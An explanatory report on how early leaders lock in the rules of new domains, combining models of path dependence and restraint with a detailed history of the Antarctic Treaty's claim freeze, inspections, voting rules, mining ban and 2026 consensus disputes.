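# Whether early leaders can lock in the rules of a new and contested technological domain

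## What it means to lock in a rule early

A new domain is a place or technology that people become able to use before anyone has settled the rules for using it. Antarctica was one in the 1950s, outer space became one soon afterwards, and frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time) is one today. The first states and companies able to act in a new domain often write its first rules, and they usually want those rules to outlast their head start.

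The Antarctic Treaty is an example. Twelve states signed it in Washington on 1 December 1959. According to BELSPO, the Belgian science policy office, all twelve had taken part in the Antarctic research of the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58. *Antarctica’s ‘Ice Curtain’ actually cracks as secretive Treaty meeting minutes released* (Walters, 2026) reported that the treaty had 58 parties by June 2026, 29 of them with a say in decisions. Forty-six states had therefore accepted terms that the first twelve signed without them. Why did they accept, and what keeps the terms in place now?

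A norm is a shared expectation about how actors in a domain should behave, whether or not it is law. An early leader is a state or company among the first able to act in a new domain, and so in a position to shape its rules. A latecomer is a state or company that becomes able to act there after the first rules exist. Lock-in occurs when a rule persists because even actors who would have chosen a different one would lose more by leaving it than by keeping it. Lock-in isn't needed to explain why a rule survives if every party would choose it again today.

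Some economists define lock-in more narrowly. In the literature that FindLaw describes, it means being stuck with an inferior standard even though a better one exists, people know about it, and switching costs are low. The broader sense suits international rules better. States seldom agree on which alternative would have been better, and they usually stay with a rule because switching costs are high.

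### Coordination rules and restraint rules

How a rule stays in force depends largely on what it requires of its followers. A coordination rule benefits each actor who follows it, as long as the others follow it too. Railway gauge is the standard example. The encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* explains that a given track width is more valuable to a railway when more of the lines it connects to use the same width. A restraint rule requires actors to forgo something they could benefit from taking, such as territory or a weapon.

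Suppose an entrant has to choose between two technical standards. The one it prefers is worth 10 to it, and the existing one is worth 6, plus 2 for every other user. With one existing user, the existing standard is worth 8, so the entrant chooses the one it prefers. With two, both are worth 10 and the entrant is indifferent. With three, the existing standard is worth 12, so the entrant joins a standard it likes less, without anyone having to enforce the choice. Leaving then becomes harder over time as more users join. Once there are ten other users, the existing standard is worth 26, and an entrant that switched alone would lose 16.

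A party keeps a rule of restraint while the gain from a breach is smaller than the chance of detection multiplied by the loss that follows detection. If the chance is 0.5 and the loss is 100, the expected loss is 50, so a party benefits from a breach only if it is worth more than 50. If a mineral discovery or a cheaper machine then raises the value of a breach to 80, the rule fails unless the chance of detection rises above 0.8 or the loss rises above 160. Inspection, which is access by outsiders to sites, equipment or records in order to check compliance, raises the chance of detection. Sanctions and retaliation increase the loss. This calculation leaves out habit and legal scruple, which make states more likely to comply than it suggests. It also leaves out the possibility that everyone sees a breach and nobody responds, which makes them less likely to comply.

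Each new follower automatically strengthens a coordination rule, by 2 in the example. New followers strengthen a restraint rule only if they watch for violations or punish them. They may even weaken it, because a state that mines while all others abstain has the market to itself. An early lead should therefore turn into lock-in much more easily for something like internet addressing, which is largely coordination, than for non-appropriation, the rule that no state may make an area its own territory by claim, use or occupation.

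Many real arrangements combine a prohibition with useful cooperation. A state that breaks the ban may also lose its place in shared meetings, data exchanges and logistics. If that place is worth 40 to the state, the loss in the example rises from 100 to 140, and the rule holds until a breach is worth more than 70. Attaching cooperation to a prohibition is one of the few things an early leader can do at the outset to make restraint last.

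### Why early choices become hard to leave

The coordination example is a small version of a model that the economist W. Brian Arthur (1983) set out in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*. Two equally common types of adopter, each with a different favourite, choose between two technologies. They arrive in random order, and each makes one permanent choice. Each technology becomes more valuable to new adopters as more people adopt it. While the two are close, everyone picks their favourite. Once one is far enough ahead, both types choose it and the other never recovers. If both types have the values used above (10 for the favourite, 6 for the other, plus 2 for each earlier user of the chosen technology), a lead of three is enough, and the order of arrival determines which technology reaches it first.

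Economists call this pattern increasing returns, meaning that each step along a path makes the next step along it more attractive. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), the published version of the model, concluded that the path an economy ends up on is not necessarily efficient, and that standard taxes and subsidies do not easily move it. In the example, a subsidy of 3 would pull an entrant away from a standard with three other users, where leaving costs 2, but not from one with ten users, where leaving costs 16.

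Two assumptions limit what the model can show about rules. First, in the working paper the technologies are open to everyone, and nobody owns, prices or promotes them. Early leaders do promote their rules, so chance plays a smaller part in which rule wins, but the same mechanism entrenches the winner. Second, increasing returns have to continue for a winner to be locked in. Arthur noted that if the benefits of growing use run out, rival technologies can share the market indefinitely.

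Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, extended the argument to political institutions. He took four sources of increasing returns from Arthur: high set-up costs, learning through use, the gains from matching what others do, and the wish to back the likely winner. All four apply to a treaty with a secretariat, trained lawyers, established procedures and a growing membership. Pierson argued that politics is more prone to lock-in than markets. Political institutions rarely face competitors. Their results are hard to judge, so mistakes go uncorrected, and the officials who would bear the burden of a change are seldom still in office when its benefits arrive.

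Some of his reasons apply to early leaders. Actors with authority can use it to rewrite the rules and gain more authority, so a small advantage widens over time. Designers of institutions also deliberately make them hard to change, because they expect rivals to hold power later. Often they can keep those rivals from changing an institution only by giving up their own ability to change it, so an early leader that wants to bind latecomers should expect to be bound too.

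The main objection comes from the economists Liebowitz and Margolis. They argue that when people can see a better option, someone can profit from financing the switch, so lock-in that anyone could have remedied should be rare. Pierson replied that this mechanism depends on patents, property rights and capital markets, and that nobody can patent a better institution. His reply is convincing for treaties but weaker for domains that companies run, where alternatives do get private funding.

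A second difficulty is that most of Pierson's examples are domestic, and a state can enforce its laws on people who dislike them. States can decline to join a treaty, and many treaties let them withdraw. But a government can also sometimes break a lock-in by ordering everyone to move at once, as Britain's did when it shifted to metric measures. In the numerical example, if ten of the eleven users moved together to the standard they preferred, and each user's payoff from it also rose by 2 for every other user, each of the ten would get 28 instead of 26. No authority can order such a move between states, so a latecomer that wants one has to persuade enough others to leave together.

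### Whose preferred rule becomes the rule

When the parties can see what is coming, the rule that gets a head start no longer gets it by accident. Krasner's *Global Communications and National Power* studied broadcasting, radio spectrum allocation, telecommunications and remote sensing. It argued that the parties mostly disagreed about which point to choose on the Pareto frontier, the set of agreements from which no party can gain without another losing. The usual account of cooperation, as a way to escape outcomes that are worse for everybody, leaves out this disagreement.

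In a simple example of Krasner's point, two states get nothing without a common standard. The first state's design gives it 10 and the second state 6, while the second state's design reverses those payoffs. Both states do better with either design than with none, but switching from one design to the other helps one state and hurts the other. The remaining dispute is over who gets the extra 4, which bargaining power decides on Krasner's account. New technology can shift that power and reopen the dispute.

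A latecomer's compliance is therefore weak evidence of consent. It may follow the rule and still regard the split as unfair, which matters once it has enough power to ask for a different one. The early leader's advantage in such a bargain is that it can act before the latecomer has built an alternative it could threaten to use.

### Why early rules are shallow and late ones change little

Acting early has a drawback, because little is known about a new technology's effects. David Collingridge described what is called the Collingridge dilemma in 1980, in a passage that Rabitz (2025) quotes in *A theory of international technology regulation*. While a technology is young and easy to control, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Collingridge was writing about controlling technology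 in general, while Rabitz built a theory of international rules on a similar problem of timing, with two mechanisms that work in opposite directions over time.

The first mechanism makes early agreement difficult. When a technology is new, governments do not know what harm it can do, whether it will work at scale, or whether it will be profitable, so they form different estimates and cannot tell what they would lose by accepting a rule. Technological capacity is also very unequal at that stage. States that have the technology enjoy its benefits and can leave some of its harms to others, while states without it see mainly the harms. For instance, governments with weak crop-biotechnology industries prefer precautionary rules on genetically modified food, while governments with strong ones prefer rules that do not restrict exports. The resulting agreements are shallow and typically take the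 form of soft law, meaning written commitments that are not legally binding, such as declarations, codes and voluntary pledges.

Both obstacles shrink as knowledge accumulates and the technology spreads, so stronger agreements become possible. By then, the second mechanism has taken effect. Industries, ministries, armed forces and universities have organised themselves around the technology and its existing rules, which makes those rules hard to depart from. The early soft law helps keep them in place, since negotiators add to it and seldom start again. Guidelines therefore become treaties over time without changing much in substance. States that act early can agree on little, and by the time they can agree on more, there is little they can change. Rabitz calls this outcome systemic inefficiency.

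He illustrates the first half with synthetic biology, the deliberate design or re-engineering of living things. Most research takes place in a handful of industrialised countries and China, and international bodies have produced non-binding guidelines on modified mosquitoes and a series of non-binding decisions on environmental uses. He uses nuclear safety for the second half, because later conventions largely turned existing guidance into law. The two cases fit the theory, but neither follows one technology through the whole sequence. The claim that states would have written better rules without lock-in is also a counterfactual that is hard to check. Weak oversight of reactors might persist simply because governments with reactors still want it weak.

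Other work supports the claim that early agreements tend to be shallow, but for a different reason. *Transnational Public Goods* (Arce and Sandler, 2001) cites Scott Barrett's finding that states are most likely to agree on treaties that improve little on what they would do anyway. If that is right, shallowness is a problem for agreements in general and need not fade as a technology matures.

The theory implies that early leaders should not expect a strong, widely accepted restraint rule when their advantage is greatest, because the advantage itself makes other states' preferences diverge from theirs. But any weak text they do get accepted is likely to supply the categories and definitions of later, harder law, so drafting matters more than it seems to at the time. The leaders will also have to work under that text after their own interests have changed.

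Rabitz's view here conflicts with a long tradition which holds that concentrated power makes cooperation easier, because a few strong states can create and maintain rules that benefit everyone else. Rabitz accepts that this may hold for some issues, but argues that in technology inequality mostly makes states' preferences diverge. The two positions are partly compatible because they describe different bargains. A small group of capable states can often agree among themselves, but agreement is harder when the rule needs the consent of states outside the group, or their restraint once they catch up. Rabitz also allows an exception for issue linkage, in which states trade concessions on unrelated matters and so reach ambitious terms despite unequal capacities. A leader that can offer such concessions is therefore better placed to reach agreement than his general theory suggests.

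His account and the arithmetic of restraint also make different predictions about what happens when the prize suddenly grows. Lock-in implies that the old rule survives with small adjustments, while the arithmetic implies that it breaks unless detection or punishment grows as well. Deciding between them requires historical evidence.

### Three tests for a lasting rule

A rule's age alone is poor evidence of lock-in, since a rule can survive for decades because nobody has wanted to break it. Three tests give better evidence, and this report applies them to Antarctica, space, the seabed, nuclear technology, internet addressing and frontier AI.

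1. **Did latecomers accept the early terms?** Joining counts for most when the latecomer had a realistic alternative, such as staying outside or building a rival arrangement. It counts for less when the rule asked nothing of a state that could not yet act in the domain. Acceptance of a new interpretation, under the old wording, is only partial acceptance.

2. **Did the rule survive a shift in power or in the value at stake?** This is the most demanding of the three, because it separates a rule that holds from one that has never been worth breaking. In the restraint example the rule looks equally solid whether a breach is worth 5 or 45. Only when the value passes 50 does anyone learn whether detection and punishment were real. A rule that has never faced such a shift has an unknown strength, however long its record.

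3. **Can those who benefit veto change?** Under a consensus rule any one participant can block a decision by objecting, so a single satisfied party can preserve the original terms against all the rest. Pierson treats requirements of this kind, such as unanimity in the European Union, as a main reason why political arrangements outlast their support. The veto does not stay with the founders, however. Latecomers acquire it when they gain a full vote, and at the Antarctic meeting of May 2026 China, which was not among the original twelve, joined Russia in blocking special protection for emperor penguins, as Jiji Press reported in *Antarctic Treaty Meeting in Hiroshima Fails to Reach Accord*. A veto also protects only the text. It cannot stop a party from reading the text differently, ignoring it or leaving.

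## How twelve states froze Antarctic claims in 1959

The Antarctic Treaty deliberately left the continent's main dispute unsettled. In the 1950s, seven states had claims to parts of Antarctica: Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom. The Argentine, British and Chilean claims overlapped on the Antarctic Peninsula, which *National Interests and Claims in the Antarctic* describes as the warmest, most accessible and most coveted part of the continent. No state claimed the sector between 90 and 150 degrees west.

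The United States and the Soviet Union made no claims and recognised none. Each reserved a "basis of claim", meaning it regarded its past activity in Antarctica as grounds for claiming land later. The treaty's other three signatories, Belgium, Japan and South Africa, had neither a claim nor a reserved basis for one.

In January 1956 The Press (1956), a New Zealand newspaper, carried a forecast that all eleven nations due to work in Antarctica over the next two years would make and sustain claims, and that each would eventually hold as much land as it could develop and use. On that view, building stations was a way to acquire territory, and a state that delayed would end up with less.

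The International Geophysical Year (IGY), a programme of coordinated research, offered a different model. It ran from July 1957 to December 1958 and involved 67 nations, according to The Antarctic Sun. American officials understood its Antarctic work to have no political implications.

The trial showed that scientists could work across disputed boundaries for eighteen months, but not what governments would do with the results afterwards. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Discussion at a Department of State-Joint Chiefs of Staff Meeting* (1958), Robert Murphy of the State Department said Moscow might announce claims based on its IGY activity. He said the United States would then find itself undecided about which areas to claim.

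### Why a freeze suited states that disagreed

Governments had already considered more ambitious solutions. In 1948 Chile rejected an American plan for Antarctica. Bowers reported in *The Ambassador in Chile (Bowers) to the Secretary of State* that Chile had cited Spitsbergen, an Arctic archipelago that ended up under Norwegian rule, as a failed condominium (joint sovereignty by several states). Chile suggested a more limited arrangement in which the interested states would exchange scientific data and declare that new bases and expeditions in the far south did not strengthen future claims.

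*Memorandum From the Director of the National Security Council Secretariat* (Boggs, 1957) shows that Washington was still studying a condominium and a United Nations trusteeship in 1957. Either plan would have required the claimants to give up or share sovereignty they believed they already had. Dividing the land among the claimants was no easier, because on the peninsula at least two of the three rivals would have had to surrender territory.

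The American reasoning is the best documented, because the State Department later published its confidential papers. In a 1955 discussion recorded by the department, an official warned that the U.S. policy of reserving its rights without claiming land would eventually limit any American claim to the sector that nobody else had claimed. Claiming land at once also had drawbacks. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the U.S. Navy, complained in January 1958 that the Navy was spending heavily at McMurdo, in the area New Zealand claimed, and might be "building a house on someone else's lot".

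By 24 January 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, wanted the United States to be ready to claim territory in Antarctica. The U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Discussion at the Department of State-Joint Chiefs of Staff Meeting* (1958) records the reply of Paul Daniels, the department's special adviser on Antarctica. Daniels argued that a very broad claim would cause conflict with friendly countries, and that a claim made during the International Geophysical Year would bring politics into the research and might send the question to the UN General Assembly. He said an international arrangement would guarantee access to the entire continent without anyone having to decide who owned it.

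Daniels also wanted the Soviet Union inside the arrangement. He argued that the Soviets would probably keep their bases whatever happened, and would redouble their efforts if the others left them out. Burke objected that Moscow did not keep its agreements. Daniels answered that an arrangement would give the United States a better chance of seeing what the Soviets were doing. Inspection mattered so much to Washington because it made the agreement useful even to officials who, like Burke, expected the Soviets to cheat.

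In May 1958 President Eisenhower invited eleven other countries, including the Soviet Union, to negotiate. His *Statement by the President Concerning Antarctica* (1958) proposed that the continent be open to all nations for scientific and other peaceful work. The twelve governments held at least 46 informal meetings before the formal conference opened in October 1959.

The Soviet Union, like the United States, had stations on land that other countries claimed, and wanted to keep working there without recognising the claims. The U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Soviet Embassy, Washington* (1959) describes a lunch that May at which the Soviet ambassador seemed impressed by how similar the two positions on claims were. He also foresaw no major difficulty over inspection. After two further meetings that week, Daniels concluded that the two governments disagreed only about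 which other states could join and how to settle disputes.

American papers are weaker evidence of what the claimants wanted, but the benefits of a freeze to them are fairly clear. It let them keep their claims and stopped the two strongest states from adding rival ones. In return, they gave up the ability to enforce those claims, which they could hardly have used against the Soviet Union anyway. According to CSIS's *Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action*, the claimants therefore insisted on two other provisions, so that nobody could threaten their homelands from land they claimed but could not administer. Article I bans military measures, and Article V bans nuclear explosions and radioactive waste.

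In *Memorandum From the Head of the Delegation to the Conference on Antarctica*, Phleger reported a joint Australian and Argentine draft that would have allowed non-military nuclear explosions after notice and consultation. The Soviet Union wanted an outright ban, partly because exceptions would make inspection harder, and the final text contains one.

Each side also checked that the freeze was mutual. France presented a draft that omitted the clause stating that signing did not mean recognising anyone else's claim. According to *Memorandum From the Head of the U.S. Delegation*, Phleger told the French that the clause was essential because the United States would accept protection for claimants but expected the same protection for states that rejected the claims.

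The American delegation's instructions were firm about who had to take part. The U.S. Department of State's *Position Paper Prepared in the Department of State* listed the seven claimants and the Soviet Union as essential parties, without whose signatures and ratifications the United States did not want a treaty. The final terms required all twelve signatories to ratify the treaty before it took effect. Any one of them could therefore have blocked it, which helps to explain why it doesn't require any of them to concede the question of ownership. Some Americans still thought it gave away too much. Myhre notes that Senator Engle called it a triumph for the Soviet Union.

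### Article IV: old claims survive, new activity stops counting

Article IV is a claim freeze, an agreement that leaves existing claims undecided and stops new activity from strengthening, weakening or adding to them. In the official text, in the United Nations' *The Antarctic Treaty* (1961), the first of the article's two paragraphs preserves every party's legal position. A claimant does not renounce its claim by signing, a state with a basis of claim does not lose or reduce it, and a state that refuses to recognise a claim may go on refusing.

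Under the second paragraph, nothing done while the treaty is in force can serve as a basis for "asserting, supporting or denying a claim" to sovereignty, or create rights of sovereignty. Parties may not make new claims or enlarge old ones during that time.

Suppose that in 1975 the Soviet Union builds a research station in the sector that Australia claims and runs it all year. Under ordinary territorial law, a state can strengthen its title by exercising authority over a place while its rivals stay silent, so the Soviet Union could present the station as occupation. Australia would have to protest, or send an official to apply Australian law there, to protect its title.

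Article IV makes these moves pointless. The Soviet Union can't announce a new claim or use the station to support any claim. Nor can it cite the station as proof that Australia doesn't control the sector, because activity can't be used to deny a claim either. Australia's claim is legally as strong or as weak as it was when the treaty took effect on 23 June 1961, whether Australia sends the official, stays silent or even flies in supplies.

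A station that the Soviet Union had built in 1956 would still count towards whatever basis of claim the country had, because it predates the treaty. The cut-off date therefore favours states that were active before 1961, and no later party can build up an equivalent record.

The treaty's wording suggests that the 1975 station could not support a claim even if the treaty ended, because the rule covers any activity that took place while the treaty was in force. The ban on making new claims, however, would end with the treaty. The Soviet Union could then announce a claim based on its activity from before the treaty, and the station would still be of practical use because it would give the country buildings, supplies and experienced staff already in place.

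The treaty also leaves some everyday questions open. If a mechanic at a station assaults a visitor, both governments might say that their own courts should hear the case. Article VIII settles the matter only for inspectors, scientists on exchange between expeditions, and the staff who accompany them, all of whom answer to the courts of their own country. In other cases, the states concerned must consult immediately and look for a solution they both accept.

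The article also does not bind states outside the treaty, so an outsider could claim land without breaking any promise. The United States had wanted terms that would make such activity unlikely. Under Article X, each party must make appropriate efforts, consistent with the UN Charter, to prevent activity in Antarctica that is contrary to the treaty's principles.

### Article VII: inspection without permission

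Article VII gives each state with a vote at the treaty's meetings, called a consultative party, the right to inspect. Each consultative party appoints observers from among its own nationals and gives their names to the others. The observers may go anywhere in Antarctica at any time and inspect all stations, installations and equipment, as well as ships and aircraft where they load or unload. Consultative parties may also observe any area from the air.

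Under the article, an inspecting state doesn't have to announce its destination or get consent from the host or the state that claims the land. It doesn't have to join other countries in a joint team either. CSIS attributes the lack of a joint-team requirement to American experience in the Korean War, when inspecting alongside several other countries had proved difficult. All parties, with or without a vote, must report their expeditions and stations in advance, along with any military personnel or equipment they plan to bring.

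The Soviet Union agreed to on-site inspection in Antarctica although it resisted it in other negotiations throughout this period. Inspection there was probably easier for it to accept than inspection at home. Phleger told the Senate that the provisions would also give the parties practical experience of international inspection. Press and McGee (2026), in *Transparency and the Importance of Mutual Assurance in the Antarctic Treaty System*, say the provisions prepared the way for inspection in later agreements, including the 1967 Outer Space Treaty.

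States soon used their right to inspect each other's stations. New Zealand inspected two American stations in 1963, and the United States inspected several sites in 1964, including two Soviet ones. Starting with a friendly country's stations helped make inspection look routine. CSIS reports 60 inspections by early 2024, 17 of them by the United States, the most of any country. Twelve countries carried out inspections in the first three decades and 22 in the next three. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reports that in January 2026 the United States inspected sites including Australian, Chinese, Indian and Russian stations.

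The published findings have been reassuring. In 2020 an American team gave about 36 hours' notice before visiting South Korean, Italian and Chinese stations in the Ross Sea region. The team had access to every part of the stations and found no weapons, military equipment or explosives. Two stations had military personnel, whom Article I allows for peaceful purposes. The CSIS account is by William Muntean, who led the inspection and so has an interest in its reputation. But the Australian Antarctic Program's *Australia conducts Antarctic Treaty inspections* similarly reported a high level of compliance at other sites, which an Australian team inspected in 2020. That team also visited Molodezhnaya, once the largest Soviet station, which no inspector had visited on the ground since 1983.

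That gap of 37 years shows how thin coverage can be. Sixty inspections in about 62 years is roughly one a year, although a single trip may cover many sites, and Britain's eight covered 138 in total. The Netherlands, Republic of Korea and United States' *Report of the Intersessional Contact Group on Inspections in Antarctica* (2017) listed Russia's year-round Progress station and China's Kunlun station among those never inspected. It dated the last inspection of Argentina's Belgrano II to 1982. The costs of ships, aircraft and staff time put some governments off. Claimants also tend to inspect the areas they claim, as Argentina and Chile had done in all their inspections.

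The duty to report in advance works even less well. CSIS found that only ten of the 29 consultative parties filed their annual report every year in the ten years before the 2023 meeting. China filed none between 2017 and 2022. Almost no party reported on some compulsory subjects, including military personnel and equipment. Some academics and think tanks also doubt that inspectors can recognise dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. Press and McGee mention this criticism but do not try to settle it.

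Inspections under Article VII make violations more likely to be detected but do little to increase what a violator loses when caught. Inspectors' reports go to the other consultative parties, and their recommendations are not binding. The United States had favoured giving the International Court of Justice compulsory jurisdiction over disputes that consultation failed to settle, but Article XI sends a dispute to the court only if every party to it consents. A state that broke the rules would therefore face embarrassment and whatever response other governments chose to make.

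A clean inspection record could mean that inspection was enough to deter cheating, or that nobody had much to gain from cheating. Some evidence suggests that the prospect of inspection changed behaviour in small ways. The U.S. Navy altered its practice before any inspector came aboard. Owen reported in *Memorandum From the Special Assistant for Antarctica* that Navy ships likely to face inspection now carried only code equipment that foreign observers could see without serious harm.

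### Article IX: who gets a vote

The twelve also agreed to consult one another regularly about plans and disputes. Article IX required their representatives to meet in Canberra within two months of the treaty taking effect and at suitable intervals afterwards. At these meetings, the representatives exchange information and recommend measures to their governments on subjects such as research, inspection and wildlife conservation. A measure takes effect only when every consultative party entitled to attend the meeting has approved it.

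This consensus rule pushed much of the bargaining into the period before each meeting. Myhre describes nine preparatory meetings in Brussels ahead of the third consultative meeting. A proposal's supporters have to satisfy in advance any government that might block it, which gives small participants more influence than majority voting would.

The treaty gives its founders a more secure vote than later members. The twelve states named in its preamble have permanent seats, and it has no provision for removing one that stops doing research. A state that joins later can vote only "during such time as" it shows its interest through substantial scientific research in Antarctica, such as by setting up a station or sending an expedition.

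Poland acceded to the treaty on 8 June 1961, fifteen days before Argentina, Australia and Chile ratified it. Poland still had to earn a vote because the preamble did not name it, whereas those three states received theirs automatically. Building the station in the earlier example would have gained Poland no land, but it could have helped Poland qualify for a vote. The treaty thus gave states a reason other than territory to build stations.

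The two tiers look like a compromise over accession. The American instructions ruled out any clause that admitted countries with a "merely political interest" in Antarctica, while the Soviet ambassador had asked why other interested countries should not join. Under Article XIII any member of the United Nations may accede, whatever its reasons, but it cannot take part in decisions unless it does research there. States outside the United Nations can join only if every consultative party agrees to invite them. At the time that condition applied to the People's Republic of China, and Washington had wanted terms consistent with its policy towards communist governments it did not recognise.

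According to the Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty, 17 of the 46 states that joined later have gained a vote, and the other 29 attend meetings without one. The treaty doesn't define "substantial" research or specify who judges it. In practice the existing consultative parties decide unanimously, so an applicant can fail for reasons unrelated to science. Canada, Belarus and Turkey all failed in May 2026. Daily Maverick (2026) attributed Canada's deadlock to opposition from China and Russia, and Belarus's to opposition from Ukraine.

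### Article XII: how the text can change

Under Article XII, the consultative parties may amend the treaty at any time if they all agree to the change and ratify it. A party without a vote cannot block an amendment, and if it does not ratify the amendment within two years of its taking effect, it counts as having withdrawn from the treaty.

A second amendment procedure became available on 23 June 1991, thirty years after the treaty took effect. The treaty has no expiry date, but any consultative party can now call a conference of all the parties to review how it works, and the conference can approve an amendment by majority. If all 58 parties attended, an amendment would need 30 votes, including at least 15 from consultative parties. It would still take effect only after all 29 consultative parties had ratified it, so any one of them could block an amendment that the other 57 parties supported.

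The difference is that members of a blocked majority can withdraw. If the amendment has not taken effect within two years of the official notice to the parties, any party may give notice of withdrawal, which takes effect two years later. A dissatisfied group would therefore need about four years from the official notice to leave this way, and the treaty contains no general right to withdraw at will. But the conference would give the group's members a chance to find one another and plan a joint departure, which actors caught in a lock-in usually lack.

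### What the first twelve kept and what they left open

The most valuable advantage for the early leaders was the cut-off in Article IV. Nine states had claims or bases of claim when they entered the treaty, and any state that joined without one gave up the chance to acquire one while the treaty lasts. The other three founders, Belgium, Japan and South Africa, did not share this advantage and gained only permanent seats. A permanent seat let a founder cut its research budget without losing its vote, which a latecomer could not do.

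The research test favoured the early leaders in a less obvious way. They already had stations, ships and people with polar experience, and they made influence depend on a condition they already met. A poor state might have had as strong an interest in the continent's future but no means of sending an expedition.

A latecomer, however, could work anywhere on the continent without asking a claimant for permission, which it could not have counted on if the seven claimants had divided the land and enforced their borders. Once it gained a vote, it could inspect the founders' stations and block their proposals on equal terms. A state that wanted influence therefore had more to gain by joining and building a station than by staying outside, while a state that wanted territory had much less reason to join.

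The founders also put no rule on minerals in the treaty, so the later dispute over mining was left to whichever states had earned a vote by then.

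## How the Antarctic rules have held since 1961

For the treaty's first sixteen years, only its twelve founders could vote at its meetings. Poland, which had joined in 1961, gained a vote in July 1977, a few months after it opened a year-round station on King George Island. West Germany followed in 1981, Brazil and India in September 1983, and China and Uruguay in October 1985.

### The charge that a club ruled the continent

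India's admission shows how flexible the treaty's research requirement for voting could be. India had tried to put Antarctica before the UN General Assembly in 1956, and in 1981 it sent its first expedition there without joining the treaty. It acceded on 19 August 1983 and gained a vote 24 days later, before it had finished a station. The consultative parties accepted India's two expeditions as sufficient research, which the treaty's loose wording allowed.

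They had reason to hurry because other states were challenging their control of Antarctica at the United Nations. In September 1982 Malaysia's prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, told the General Assembly that uninhabited land such as Antarctica should belong to the international community. In 1983 Malaysia and Antigua and Barbuda put the "Question of Antarctica" on the Assembly's agenda. Malaysia objected that a small group of mostly rich states was governing about a tenth of the world's land in closed meetings and had begun to negotiate over its minerals. It wanted the United Nations to be involved and the continent to be treated as common heritage, with its resources shared internationally.

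The treaty parties replied that any member of the United Nations could join, that any party doing substantial research could vote, and that the treaty kept the continent peaceful for everyone. Malaysia answered that few developing countries could afford an expedition. That was a fair objection to the research test, but it lost much of its political force because India, Brazil and China, the developing countries best able to lead a rival arrangement, all had votes by 1985.

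Starting in 1985, the UN General Assembly passed resolutions that most treaty parties refused to vote on. In some of them, the Assembly asked the parties to exclude South Africa's apartheid government from their meetings. The resolutions were not binding, and South Africa kept its permanent seat. The campaign softened in the 1990s, and the Assembly last debated the question in 2005. Malaysia joined the treaty in 2011 as a party without a vote.

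Malaysia's accession in 2011 is better evidence of lock-in than that of a state without alternatives, because Malaysia had majority support in the General Assembly and so a realistic alternative to joining. But by then the treaty parties had also banned mining, and one of Malaysia's main complaints had been that a few states might divide up the minerals.

### Minerals: a failed convention and a ban without an end date

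The consultative parties spent six years negotiating rules for mining, and in June 1988 they adopted the Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities in Wellington. Under the convention, nobody could have explored for minerals or mined in an area until a commission of states agreed by consensus to open it. A committee of four claimant states and six non-claimants would then have supervised the area. Any state claiming that area would have had a seat, as would the United States and the Soviet Union. Claimants would have had a say over mining on the land they claimed, without other states having to recognise their claims.

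The mining convention needed ratification by 16 of the 20 consultative parties that had negotiated it, including every state required to form its committees, so in practice any of the seven claimants could block it. In January 1989 an Argentine supply ship, the *Bahía Paraíso*, ran aground off the Antarctic Peninsula and leaked fuel, and in March the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil in Alaska. Australia announced in May that it would not sign. France also opposed the convention, and both governments called for a ban on mining instead. The negotiators had adopted the convention by consensus, but no state ever ratified it.

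The replacement took little more than two years. The parties signed the Protocol on Environmental Protection, usually called the Madrid Protocol, on 4 October 1991, and it took effect on 14 January 1998. Article 7 prohibits any activity relating to mineral resources other than scientific research. The ban does not fit easily with Rabitz's theory that agreements reached late change little, because it was much stricter than the rule it replaced. But his theory depends on industries organising themselves around a technology, and no mining industry had done so in Antarctica. States could accept the ban easily because they had no mines there to close.

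The mining ban has no expiry date, though people often say that it expires in 2048. This misunderstanding has been common enough to concern the treaty parties: the Antarctic Treaty Secretariat's *ATCM XLV Final Report* (2023) has an appendix of changes to the secretariat's website text about the ban.

The consultative parties can amend the Protocol, including its mining ban, at any time if they all agree and ratify the change. From 14 January 2048, any one of them can also call a review conference, which can adopt amendments without unanimity.

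If a government calls the conference and proposes to allow mining, the proposal needs a majority of the Protocol's parties, which would be 22 of the 42 it had in 2024. The majority must include three-quarters of the 26 states that were consultative parties in October 1991. That means 20 of those states have to vote in favour, so any seven of them can defeat the proposal.

The amendment then takes effect only if three-quarters of the current consultative parties (22 of 29) ratify it, including all 26 that held that status in 1991. Any one of those 26 can therefore block it at this stage, and they include Poland, India, Brazil and China as well as the founders. Bulgaria, Ukraine and the Czech Republic gained their votes after 1991 and cannot block it alone.

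Article 25 also keeps the mining ban in place unless a binding legal regime is in force that provides a way to decide whether mining is acceptable and on what terms. That regime must protect the positions on sovereignty that Article IV preserves. To lift the ban, a conference would therefore have to negotiate something like the 1988 convention again.

A state can leave the Protocol in only one way, which the United States demanded before it agreed to sign. If an amendment adopted by the conference has not taken effect within three years, any party may give notice and leave two years later. For example, if a conference adopted an amendment in 2049 and Chile refused to ratify it, the first states could leave in 2054. The Antarctic Treaty would still apply to a state that left. Any mine it opened could not support a claim to the land, other states could inspect the site, and nobody could give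 investors secure title to the deposit.

These procedures would make the mining ban hard to repeal, but nobody has yet had a strong reason to try, because ice, distance and cost have kept the value of a breach low. Russia claims credit for the "overwhelming majority" of marine surveys of East Antarctica's potential 70 billion tons of oil and gas, according to Daily Maverick's *Antarctic diplomacy in plain English* (2025). Article 7 permits scientific research, and the same seismic data can serve a geologist or an oil company, so a government could look for oil and gas without openly breaking the ban. No one yet knows whether the ban would hold if breaking it became more valuable.

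### Consensus and the emperor penguin

At the meeting in Hiroshima in May 2026, most parties wanted to designate the emperor penguin a specially protected species. The *Host Country Communiqué* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2026) gives their reasoning. The treaty's environmental committee had already adopted guidelines that leave the assessment of extinction risk in such decisions to the Scientific Committee on Antarctic Research. The scientific committee had followed the guidelines and classed the penguin as endangered because the sea ice it depends on is declining.

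China and Russia refused the designation. According to The Straits Times' *Antarctic talks fail to better protect emperor penguins* (2026), the meeting's chairman, Hideki Uyama, told reporters that China accepted that emperor penguins were at risk and that protecting them should be a priority, but considered the designation "premature" and wanted the parties to pursue alternatives. Russia sided with China.

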